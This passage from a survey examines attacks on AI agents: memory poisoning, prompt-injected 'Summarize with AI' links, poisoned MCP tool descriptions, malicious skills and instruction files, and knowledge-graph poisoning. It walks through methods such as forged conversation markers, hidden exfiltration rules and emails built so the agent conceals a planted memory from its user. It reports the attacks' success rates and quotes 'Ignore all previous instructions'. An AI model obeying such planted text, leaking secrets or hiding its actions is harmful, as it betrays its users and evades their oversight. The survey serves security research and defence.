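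The core memory also explains why the effect lasted. In the mixed sequences, the share of tasks affected fell with distance from the planted text for the other four systems, but for Letta it stayed at around 15% even more than 30 sessions later. When the planted text came after the harmless history, Letta's share was zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what the background process promoted to the core, so that the planted text rarely got in.

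The table does not reliably rank the designs, because each system ran with its own search settings. A-MEM returned 5 notes per request, for example, while Mem0 returned up to 20 results. The results also depend on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini, the optimised texts affected 85% of runs on Memora and 2% on Graphiti. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta put the planted text into the context of every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of those tasks.

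### How poison gets into new entries

Poison can last because the original entry stays in memory, which the researchers call persistence. It can also spread to entries that the system writes or changes later, which they call propagation.

The researchers left any old memories the agent retrieved out of the record sent to the memory system, so that the system wouldn't copy them into each new entry. The poison still spread, because the record includes the agent's tool calls. When an agent follows a planted instruction to send an email, the memory system stores a new entry in which the agent completed a task and sent that email. Some systems also revise old entries when new material arrives, which can carry the instruction into a note that used to be harmless.

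To measure this, let $o_{j,t}$ be 1 if session $t$ of run $j$ retrieves an original poisoned entry, and let $d_{j,t}$ be 1 if it retrieves a poisoned entry from a later session. Among the sessions that retrieved any poison, the share that retrieved a later entry is

$$\frac{\sum_{j,t}d_{j,t}}{\sum_{j,t}\max(o_{j,t},\,d_{j,t})}$$

This share was between 18% (Graphiti) and 40% (A-MEM) for plain texts, and between 37% and 63% for optimised texts. In most of these sessions, the original entry came back as well.

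Yang and colleagues argue that several poisoned entries can make an instruction look like established practice and so make the agent more likely to follow it. That is plausible, since EHRAgent also copied its own saved mistakes. But their figures can't prove it, because an agent that obeys more often also writes more entries about having obeyed.

The spread makes removal harder. Among the sessions with optimised texts, 37% to 63% of those that retrieved poison would still have received some if an operator had hidden only the original entries. A thorough clean-up has to find every session that read the original entry and check what the agent saved afterwards. MemoryDojo doesn't test clean-up, but *MemSecBench* (2026) includes it, following each of 310 cases through writing, acting and forgetting.

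### Getting into a memory with ordinary questions

Earlier attacks on memory reported higher success rates than most of those in MemoryDojo, often above 90%. Part of the difference comes from what the earlier attacks allowed the attacker to do. AgentPoison's attacker could add entries directly to the agent's memory, while the attacker in MINJA, a 2025 attack, is another user of the agent.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack on agents that keep one memory for all their users, as a hospital's records agent might. To make the agent give patient B's data to anyone who asks about patient A, an attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds that A's data are now under B's number. The agent looks up B, answers, and saves the question along with its own reasoning.

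The attacker then asks more questions about A, each with a shorter remark. The agent retrieves its earlier answers as examples, so it needs less prompting each time to make the same substitution. Eventually, the memory holds an ordinary question about A paired with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves that entry and copies the reasoning.

Nearly all the attacker's queries got the false reasoning into memory (the 98.2% in Chu's survey), and the agent then repeated it for 76.8% of the victims' queries. The second figure was 57% for swapping patients, 90% for swapping drugs and 99% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

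The attack depends on users sharing a memory. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that if each user has a separate memory, the attacker first has to get into the victim's account, but they still consider that easier than getting an operator's access.

Each of MINJA's early questions contains a suspicious remark that a filter might catch. *MemIncept*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids this by using a set of harmless-looking questions that mislead the agent only in combination. An optimiser adjusts the questions so that together they lead to the attacker's outcome and each one resembles what a victim is likely to ask. InceptionRAG used the same approach with documents instead of memories.

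### What was already in the memory

A poisoned entry has less competition in an empty memory. In the MINJA tests, the medical agent started with four saved examples and the other agents with none. Other users then asked 30 to 50 harmless questions, but none about the victim patient, drug or product, so nearly everything in memory on that subject came from the attacker.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient swap with six harmless entries already in memory, two of them correct answers about the same patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. The poison mostly didn't get into memory with GPT-4o-mini, whereas with Llama it nearly always did, but the agent followed the correct examples.

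This is a striking drop for two entries, but the test was small. It used one pair of patients and two attack questions at a time, while Dong and colleagues had used 15 questions. Using four questions instead of two made little difference. The agent also found similar questions by counting the letters that differed, a cruder method than comparing vectors.

Dong and colleagues' results suggest that the protection depends on what the harmless entries are about. When they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, success at swapping patients fell from 69% to 31%, but for drugs and shopping it stayed above 80%. They think this is because questions about different patients are short and look much alike, so harmless entries compete with the poisoned ones even when they concern a different patient.

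Competition also seems to explain the effect of the harmless history in MemoryDojo. With A-MEM, that history cut retrieval of the planted text from 70% of later tasks to 38%. Once the text was in the context, the agent acted on it about 12% of the time, with or without the history. A well-used memory makes the agent less likely to retrieve poisoned text, but there is little sign that it makes the agent more sceptical of what it retrieves.

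### Which stage the success rate measures

Some of the highest figures count a success as soon as the poison is in memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, use "attack success rate" in this sense. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases and covers four ways in which an agent comes to write a memory:

- Some text in its context explicitly tells it to.
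- Its standing instructions tell it to keep useful information.
- Its context is filling up or the session is ending, so it condenses the conversation into a summary.
- It has finished a task and turns the steps into a reusable procedure.

An attacker can target any of these. To get a claim into a summary, the attacker can repeat it in several places, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. A web page can also state a false fact that looks worth keeping, without any instruction to save it.

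Dash and colleagues tested two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. On average, OpenClaw saved the poison to memory in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. A saved entry then influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying these averages gives a rough success rate for the whole attack of 6% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

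OpenClaw saves things less readily than Hermes. It stored bare false facts in only 8% of cases, compared with 65% for Hermes. Hermes also loads its saved memory into the context at the start of each session, much as Letta does with its core memory, while OpenClaw in this experiment looked up memories only when the model called a search tool. Saving readily and loading memory automatically help an assistant remember long projects, but they also make Hermes easier to poison.

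*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), another ICML paper, separated the stages more carefully. It studied sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document or web page makes an assistant save a made-up fact about its user. The fact has no effect until it is relevant to a conversation. GPT-5.5 saved the made-up fact in up to 99.8% of trials.

That figure is for facts meant to change how the assistant talks, such as a supposed preference for a brand. Facts meant to change what an agent does were harder to plant, and the models differed much more from one another. The table follows this second kind through three stages, for cases where the later task was on a related subject.

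| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved to memory | 91.5% | 6.5% |
| Retrieved in a related task, once saved | 96% | 94% |
| Acted on, once retrieved | 79% | 60% |
| All three, multiplied | about 69% | about 4% |

Across the six models in the study, the whole attack chain succeeded at rates between 3% and 66% in related agent tasks. Claude rarely saved the poison to memory, but it wasn't much better than the other models at ignoring a false memory once it had one.

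The main result of *Hidden in Memory* is that agents acted on the false memory in 60% to 89% of cases where the system had retrieved it. The abstract in the conference's listing mistakenly gives the same range "among successful injections", which would be a larger group. The error matters little for related tasks, because the system retrieved 94% to 98% of the saved memories, but it matters more for unrelated tasks, where the system retrieved 13% to 18%.

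The same caution applies to *InjecMEM* (2026), whose attack needs just one conversation with the agent. The paper reports retrieval of up to 35.4% and attack success of up to 76.6% on a system called MemoryOS. An attack that works only through a retrieved entry can't succeed more often than the entry is retrieved, so the second figure presumably counts only cases where the entry was retrieved, or comes from a different test. If it counts only those cases, the whole attack would work at most about 27% of the time.

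### Whether the later task matches the poison

MemoryDojo's later tasks are the next ones in the sequence, and many have little to do with the planted text. In the mixed sequences on A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 22% of later tasks from the field the text was written for, and in 4% of the others. Pulipaka and colleagues found an even larger gap, with the whole chain working at most 5% of the time for unrelated requests.

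Many other studies test each false memory with a request related to it. In one scenario from Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), *When Agents Remember Too Much*, an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed, and the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague. The researchers tried 16 such scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, on five memory systems that already held a simulated working week. The false information got into memory about 98% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time.

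Three of those systems, A-MEM, Letta and Mem0, are also in MemoryDojo, where the plain texts affected 8% to 21% of later tasks. The two results are compatible, since the 60% figure better reflects what happens when the user makes the request the attacker planned for, while MemoryDojo's figures better reflect ordinary work. An attacker who knows that the user writes to a certain colleague every day can expect a rate closer to 60%.

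The strongest results for a complete attack come from an email attack called MemGhost, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested on OpenClaw and other working agents with a real mail server. The attacker sends one email, never communicates with the agent and doesn't know which model it uses. The attack counts as a success only if the agent saves the false memory, its reply to the user doesn't reveal this, and the memory changes its behaviour in a later session:

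$$\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{saved}}\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{hidden}}\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{effective}}\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the email and $\omega$ is the agent's unknown set-up. The researchers trained a language model to write such emails by having it practise on an imitation agent. The model's reward depended on what the imitation agent saved and on how little the agent's reply revealed. A memory saved in a file that the agent loads in every session earned the full reward for location, while one that the agent would have to search for earned a fifth of that.

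On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the whole attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases when the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, and in 75% when the user asked it to check. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71% and 48%. Five simpler attacks written by hand never worked on either model. MemGhost also succeeded 86% of the time when the researchers replaced OpenClaw's memory files with Mem0, the system that lost the most poison in MemoryDojo.

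This is far above the roughly 6% that MPBench's figures imply for OpenClaw. The model was different, and MemGhost's emails came from a training process that rewarded getting into the files OpenClaw always loads. The choice of test cases also raised the rate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues put each of 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw's memory and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour, because a memory with no effect can't test an attack. The 87.5% therefore applies to false memories already known to work, and an attacker using an untested one should expect a lower success rate.

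The attack also relies on the user not asking what the agent did. When the researchers added a request for the agent to list what it had checked and done, success fell from 75% to 2% on OpenClaw and from 48% to 23% on the Claude agent with Sonnet 4.6. The request mostly exposed the attack without preventing it. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, so a user who read the reply would have to delete it. When the agent checks the mail on a schedule, there may be no reply to read.

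## Companies writing to assistants' memories: the "Summarize with AI" buttons

The attacks on memory described so far took place in researchers' own test systems. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying something similar on the public, using buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" on their web pages. Clicking one opened the visitor's AI assistant with a request for a summary that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

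### What the link carries

A web link can carry data after the page's address, so a link can open a search engine with the search words already typed in. Most major assistants accept requests the same way. The company writes a request, encodes it in a link and puts the link behind a button. When a visitor clicks the button, the assistant opens in the visitor's own account with the request filled in. In the cases Microsoft describes, the request then runs automatically.

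The first part of the request asks for the summary that the button offers. One health service used its link to request the key insights from an article, then tell the assistant to remember the service as a "source of expertise for future reference". An event-planning company wanted the assistant to remember it as "the universal lead platform for event planning". In the most aggressive links, companies included whole paragraphs of marketing copy for the assistant to remember, including product features.

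If the assistant complies, it saves a note that looks like something the user asked for. When Microsoft demonstrated this with a made-up productivity website, the assistant stored the site in its memories as a trusted source. The note can enter the context when the user later asks for advice, and it can last for many sessions, as Yang and colleagues found in MemoryDojo.

The attacker needs no access to the assistant and only has to get a user to click a link. The text planted in the link then reaches the assistant as the user's own request, whereas a poisoned email reaches an agent as a tool result, which a developer can train the model to distrust. One of the protections Microsoft lists for Copilot separates the user's instructions from outside content, but it seems unlikely to catch a request that appears to come from the user. Another protection, filtering for known patterns, has a better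 chance.

### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health, law and recipes. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. One request promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or how many memories or recommendations changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. The links are real, but Microsoft illustrates the harm with an invented finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation, and adds that this "isn't a thought experiment".

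Pulipaka and colleagues measured high saving rates, so it is plausible that some attempts worked. But they planted their made-up facts in documents and web pages, so those rates can't be assumed to hold for links.

The 31 companies are probably an undercount. The buttons sit on web pages, and a link entered this sample only if someone emailed it. Searching for suspicious links is also harder than it sounds. Microsoft published a search that its customers can run on their own email, which looks for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite" in the request. It reads only two of the fields in which a link can carry a request. Marketing guides use different fields for Google's Gemini and for the version of Grok inside X, so the search would miss those links. (Microsoft may have used a broader search for its own count.)

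### Free tools for marketers

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that anyone can download. The idea goes back to June 2025, when the marketer Yesilyurt (2025) proposed it in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* as a remedy for falling traffic from Google. Yesilyurt named the method CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", and gave away a link generator and a WordPress plugin. Yesilyurt also suggested running a campaign before Black Friday, so that assistants would already have the brand in memory when shoppers asked what to buy.

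Yesilyurt's evidence that the method works consists of screenshots of traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. The screenshots don't show whether a saved memory brought any of that traffic. Yesilyurt also warned that the free version of ChatGPT might not be able to summarise a page from its link alone.

An open-source software package, also called citemet, existed by November 2025, and Microsoft names it in its report. Berry explains in *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* that a developer supplies a page, a brand name and a template, and the package produces links for at least eight AI services. Berry also tells marketers that each share leaves a lasting impression on the assistant, but this doesn't distinguish chat history from saved memory. An old chat affects later answers only if the assistant looks it up or has saved something from it.

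### Earlier demonstrations on ChatGPT and Amazon's cloud

Security researchers showed that outsiders could write to a commercial assistant's memory well before marketers took an interest in doing so. OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in February 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). By May, the researcher Johann Rehberger had planted false memories in three ways, which he described in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

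Rehberger was able to add memories through a Google document. When he referred to it in a chat, ChatGPT saved every bullet point as a separate memory. An uploaded image also worked. Web pages were harder because ChatGPT at first would not save anything from them. Rehberger got around this a few times by putting a request for a picture on the page along with the request for a memory. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than treating it as a security vulnerability.

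Rehberger then used false memories to steal data. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, from September 2024, describes a planted memory containing instructions for ChatGPT to display an invisible image from his server in every later conversation, with the user's messages written into the image's address. ChatGPT's Mac app sent the messages to the server when it loaded the image. OpenAI had added a check on such addresses to the web version in December 2023, but the Mac app was released with the same vulnerability.

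OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024 by blocking the leak through images, but web pages and documents could still write to memory. The fix stops a planted memory from sending stolen data out through images. It wouldn't affect a memory planted by a "Summarize with AI" button to promote a brand, because that memory works through the assistant's ordinary answers.

OpenAI also had ChatGPT leave web browsing to a separate model with no access to the user's memories. The security company Tenable described a way around this in *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025). Instructions on a web page, for example in a reader's comment, made the browsing model print further instructions, which the main model followed. Tenable could plant and extract memories this way, and OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published. Radware's *ZombieAgent* used a shared file. Once ChatGPT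 had saved the file's instructions to memory, it carried out the attacker's task before answering each new question.

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested an agent built on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI applications. The agent was a travel assistant that could book trips and read web pages. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and Bedrock saves the summary as memory. The attack targeted that summary:

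1. The user gives the chatbot a link from the attacker, and the chatbot fetches the page. The page contains invisible text.
2. When the session ends, the fetched text goes to the summarising model along with the rest of the conversation. The invisible text includes a forged marker for the end of the conversation, so the model treats what follows as instructions from the operator.
3. The model copies those instructions into its summary, under the made-up heading "validation goal".
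4. Days later the user returns to book a trip. Bedrock puts the summary into the agent's standing instructions, and the agent makes the booking and sends the details to the attacker's server.

The first chat looked normal because the planted text was written for the summarising model and was unrelated to the user's question. Bedrock can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

Unit 42 ran the test with Guardrails, Bedrock's optional protections, turned off. Amazon replied that customers can prevent the attack by turning on Guardrails with the setting for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock's built-in protections can mitigate it. The test therefore shows what can happen to a minimally protected agent, but provides little evidence of how the attack would affect a typical Bedrock customer.

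### Attacks in use and attacks on paper

The 31 companies Microsoft identified are the best-documented case of memory poisoning outside the laboratory. There is also some evidence of more hostile use. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, lists a "Memory Implant" among the techniques of malicious skills (add-on packages that users install) for OpenClaw, the personal agent that MemGhost attacked. Installing a malicious skill already gives the attacker access, and changing the agent's memory is presumably a way to keep it.

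Larger surveys have found plenty of text on the public web meant to influence models, but it mostly affects a model while the model reads the page. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and added results from two other search services. They found 1,521 hidden or visible instructions meant to improve someone's reputation, spread over 139 hosts. Some were demands for positive reviews. On one site, 540 pages had an instruction for models to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other.

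In the researchers' tests on 13 models, compliance with injected instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. That figure isn't a good guide to the buttons, because the researchers searched for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found mostly blunt commands and would probably have missed a polite request to remember a company.

Google ran a similar search and reported in April 2026 that businesses were using injected text to promote themselves. Its count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were crude. In March, Unit 42 reported finding malicious websites in real traffic that used injected text, including some that promoted a phishing site posing as a betting company. These findings show that people are trying to manipulate the models that read the web, but not that anyone's saved memory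 changed.

Much of the press coverage of memory poisoning in 2026 concerned demonstrations or invented scenarios. In July, *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* (Pal, 2026) covered GhostWriter, an attack that researchers had built. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model from the security company Forcepoint. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still cited Forcepoint's warning.

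In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan presents Forcepoint's fictional scenario of a travel advice page with hidden text that names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. An assistant saves this as a fact, and a month later it recommends the company to a user whose flight is cancelled. The accompanying simulation is a short program with no language model. It looks for phrases that the malicious page contains, so the attack succeeds by design.

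Faizan also proposes scoring each memory for risk before the assistant relies on it. In the simulation, a memory gets 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed it and 25 more for each of four kinds of suspicious wording, and the agent rejects it once it reaches 50. An unconfirmed note containing the word "booking" would reach 50, so a travel assistant could reject harmless notes. Faizan presents the program only as an illustration, and it is useful for that purpose, but it provides no evidence about how often such pages manipulate real assistants.

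### Where promotion becomes poisoning

The companies in Microsoft's report might object to the word "poisoning". Many of their websites looked legitimate, and some may be good sources. Yesilyurt argues that every website in a search index already feeds language models, and that the buttons only let a company guide how its content is introduced. Berry adds that visitors get a useful summary. Berry does warn marketers against "manipulative prompts", but gives "Ignore all previous instructions" as the example and reasons that AI platforms detect and ignore such commands.

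The comparison with search engines overlooks whose words the assistant saves. A company that improves its web page is still speaking for itself, and the search engine can compare the page with its rivals. With one of these buttons, the company's words reach the assistant as if the visitor had written them. The assistant may then save a note that the visitor trusts the company, when the visitor only wanted a summary. "Memory poisoning" is a fair name for this because the note is false even if the company is excellent.

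Yesilyurt and Berry compare the method to building an email list, but people generally know when they join an email list and can see who is writing to them afterwards. The marketing agency Cyberset comes closer to a fair version in *Boost AI Visibility with Social Sharing Buttons*, which advises that users should know before they click if a button will ask the assistant to keep a domain in memory. A button labelled "Summarize this and remember us" would be ordinary promotion, much like an invitation to bookmark the page.

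Intent and duration matter too. Google counts some injected text as benign, such as an instruction asking an assistant to add relevant context to its summary of a page, but notes that the same technique would be malicious if it added misinformation. Such an instruction affects a summary of the author's own page, whereas a saved memory can affect a conversation months later about which of several companies to use, when the user has forgotten clicking the button. Even within the marketing trade, *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* (Virji, 2026) classes hidden instructions as "black-hat", the industry's term for tactics that break the rules.

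Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, and Microsoft recommends doing this regularly. But a planted entry such as "Considers this site a trusted source for health advice" looks like an ordinary preference unless the assistant has also recorded where it came from. Deceptive buttons are also hard to filter automatically, because they can send the assistant exactly the same words as honest ones. Only the label on the web page differs, and the assistant never receives it.

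## Poisoned tool descriptions, skills and databases: the MCPTox tests

Every tool a user adds to an agent comes with a description written by the tool's maker. The model usually can't inspect the tool's code, so it relies on the description to decide which tool to call and with what inputs. An attacker who writes or changes the description can therefore reach the model before the user asks for anything.

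### How a description reaches the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, lets agents use tools made by other people. The user works in a program called the host, which connects to one or more MCP servers. A server can be a program on the user's computer or an online service. The host gets tool descriptions from each server and puts them all into the model's context.

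Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the protocol doesn't limit the length or content of a tool description. Descriptions from all connected servers also share one context, so a sentence in one server's description can change how the model uses another server's tool.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* disclosed the attack in April 2025 and named it tool poisoning. The security company's researchers made a tool that adds two numbers. Its description contained hidden instructions to read the user's SSH key and a settings file that often holds passwords, and to pass both to the tool as a "sidenote". When they asked Cursor, a coding agent, to use the tool, it read the files and sent their contents to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but even the expanded view of the request didn't show the key.

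In a second experiment, they connected Cursor to the malicious server and a trusted one that could send email. This time the adding tool's description contained a rule that all emails had to go to the attacker's address, with a made-up technical reason. Cursor sent the user's emails there even when the user had named another recipient. The agent doesn't have to call the adding tool, because the rule is already in the context when the user asks for an email. The activity log then shows only the trusted tool sending an email.

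Checking a tool before approving it doesn't fully protect the user, because the server can later replace a harmless description with a malicious one. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. Shaikh and Montaruli examined 11 popular agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop, and found that none compared a tool's new description with the old one. They reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's development kit, who rejected the report and said the host should provide protection by reviewing tool calls.

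A poisoned description can affect every session until the user disconnects the server. Disconnecting removes the description, but not anything the agent has saved to memory.

### What MCPTox tested

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often such descriptions work. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, had language models write poisoned tools to accompany them, and checked the results by hand. In each test, the model received an ordinary request and the real server's tool list with one poisoned tool added, and the researchers recorded which calls it made.

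| Kind of attack | Example | Cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking a direct request | The user asks for the time, and the clock tool's description requires reading a private key first | 224 | 36.7% |
| Hijacking a related task | The user asks for a new file, and the description of a "security check" tool requires reading a private key before any file operation | 548 | 26.7% |
| Changing an input | The user asks to send an email, and another tool's description requires a different recipient | 725 | 46.7% |

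(Wang and colleagues give a total of 1,348 cases, but these three counts add up to 1,497.)

Changing an input may work best because the agent still makes the call the user asked for, with only one detail wrong. In all three kinds, a legitimate tool has to do the harm. If $V$ is the set of tests in which the model gave a valid reply, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(q,t)\in V}\mathbf{1}\big[M(p,\,T\cup\{t\},\,q)\text{ calls a tool in }T\text{ to do what }t\text{ demands}\big]$$

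where $q$ is the request, $t$ is the poisoned tool and $T$ is the set of real tools. A model that called the poisoned tool itself counted as having withstood the attack, which happened in 18.9% of the failures. A looser definition would have given higher rates.

The researchers tested 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually just carried on with the user's request.

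The wording of a poisoned description strongly affected whether the attack worked. Wang and colleagues gave each description a condition for acting, an action and a plausible reason. On one small model, these descriptions worked 41.8% of the time. Bare commands taken from InjecAgent, a set of tests for instructions hidden in tool results, worked 0.1% of the time when placed in descriptions. A bare command can work in a tool result because the result is the latest thing the model has read, but the model can easily overlook a command in a long list of descriptions if it has no link to the task.

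Making the instruction more insistent raised the attacks' success rate only slightly on average. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, marking the instruction as important cut the success rate of attacks that changed inputs from 47.7% to 6.4%.

### Whether better models resist

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Their results for Qwen3, an open model that comes in several sizes, support only part of this conclusion.

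| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made models of every size much more vulnerable, but size itself had no consistent effect. Some of the low attack success rates may also reflect poor tool use, because a model that struggles to use tools will also struggle to carry out the attacker's request.

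Shaikh and Montaruli tested newer models in July 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, each through 11 frameworks and once without one. The agent could read files and send web requests, and one file contained a planted secret. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a call that served the attacker, or if their own server received a request from the agent. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded.

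| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The secret reached the researchers' server in only about 3% of trials, but this figure understates the danger. In half of the successful attacks, the agent called the malicious server's own tool, which logged the call without passing it on. A real attacker would own that server and would already have whatever the call contained.

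DeepSeek-R1's 3.6% is puzzling because the same model scored 70.9% in MCPTox. The two studies used different attacks and different definitions of success, and R1 may also have had trouble making working tool calls in the newer test. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model finished its tasks without an attack, so a low rate could reflect either resistance or trouble using the tools. The evidence of resistance is better for Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. But in 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and made the call anyway.

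Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, while Mistral Large got worse from one version to the next. So greater capability alone doesn't make a model safe or vulnerable, and the developer's training probably matters more. The low rates may also be partly specific to these attacks, which came from published techniques that could have been in newer models' training data.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) points to a smaller improvement. It covers WebMCP, a proposed way for web pages to offer tools to agents, and measures how often an agent calls a malicious tool. Across five attacks that relied on the wording of tool descriptions, the average success rate fell from 53% with GPT-4o to 37% with GPT-5.4, and from 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 18% with Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks on weaknesses in the protocol still worked almost every time.

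The choice of framework made little difference in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. In nine of the 12 set-ups, attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time, and none of the frameworks checked descriptions for instructions. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it rejects any tool with the same name as an existing one, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. LangChain's developers rejected two reports from the researchers, replying that their library is supposed to pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them.

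### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. At the start of a session, the agent reads a short description of each skill. When a request matches a skill, the agent loads the full instructions and runs the code they call for. Skills run on the user's computer with the user's privileges, and people download them from public marketplaces that usually don't review them.

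*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most carefully checked count of malicious skills. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026, and a search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with fake passwords, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630 of all the skills collected. A single actor, who imitated well-known brands, was behind 54% of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The true number is probably higher, because each test lasted only 60 seconds and many of the other flagged skills contained triggers that didn't fire in that time.

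Some marketplaces were much worse. ClawHub, which serves the OpenClaw agent, required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills there to 12 accounts. The skills stole passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers also inflated the download counts, so the counts don't show how many people installed the skills. *Technical Report* (2026) reports only 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, but it includes only those its researchers had confirmed by hand, and they hadn't had time to check everything their scanner flagged.

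In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found little variety. The instructions in 86% of them listed malware as a prerequisite, often under names like "openclaw-agent". Two accounts had published 81% of the collection.

Liu and colleagues found that 84% of the flaws in the malicious skills they studied were in SKILL.md rather than in scripts. But only a third of the flaws were attempts to manipulate the model's judgement, such as instructions to ignore safety rules or hide something from the user. The most common flaw was a command to download and run outside code.

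### TrapDoor and agents' instruction files

Attackers have also targeted the instruction files that coding agents read in each project. In May 2026, the security company Socket described a campaign called TrapDoor, which spread more than 34 malicious packages through the public code libraries for JavaScript, Python and Rust (The Hacker News, 2026). When a developer installed, imported or compiled one of the packages, its code searched the computer for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

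According to Socket, several of the JavaScript packages also planted text in .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md, the files that give Cursor and Claude Code their standing instructions for a project. The text contained hidden instructions to run a "security scan" that would find the developer's secrets and send them out. If a developer removed the package but missed the altered file, the agent would still read those instructions in each new session.

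The attackers also submitted such files as proposed changes to well-known AI projects, including LangChain. Socket thinks they were testing whether the files could get in through ordinary contributions. The Hacker News reports no case of an agent following the instructions.

### Oracle Poisoning: false entries in a knowledge graph

A tool with an accurate description and clean code can still return false data. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as nodes joined by labelled links. The graph described a large body of software. Its 42 million nodes included functions and packages, and a link could record that one function calls another.

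The agent queries the graph in a database language and gets exact matches, so the attacker doesn't need to make a text resemble the user's question, as in PoisonedRAG. In the researchers' notation, the attacker changes the graph $G$ into $G'$ so that

$$A(T(G'))\neq A(T(G))$$

where $T$ is the query tool and $A$ is the agent's conclusion. The agent's reasoning can be perfectly sound, because the error is in the facts it receives.

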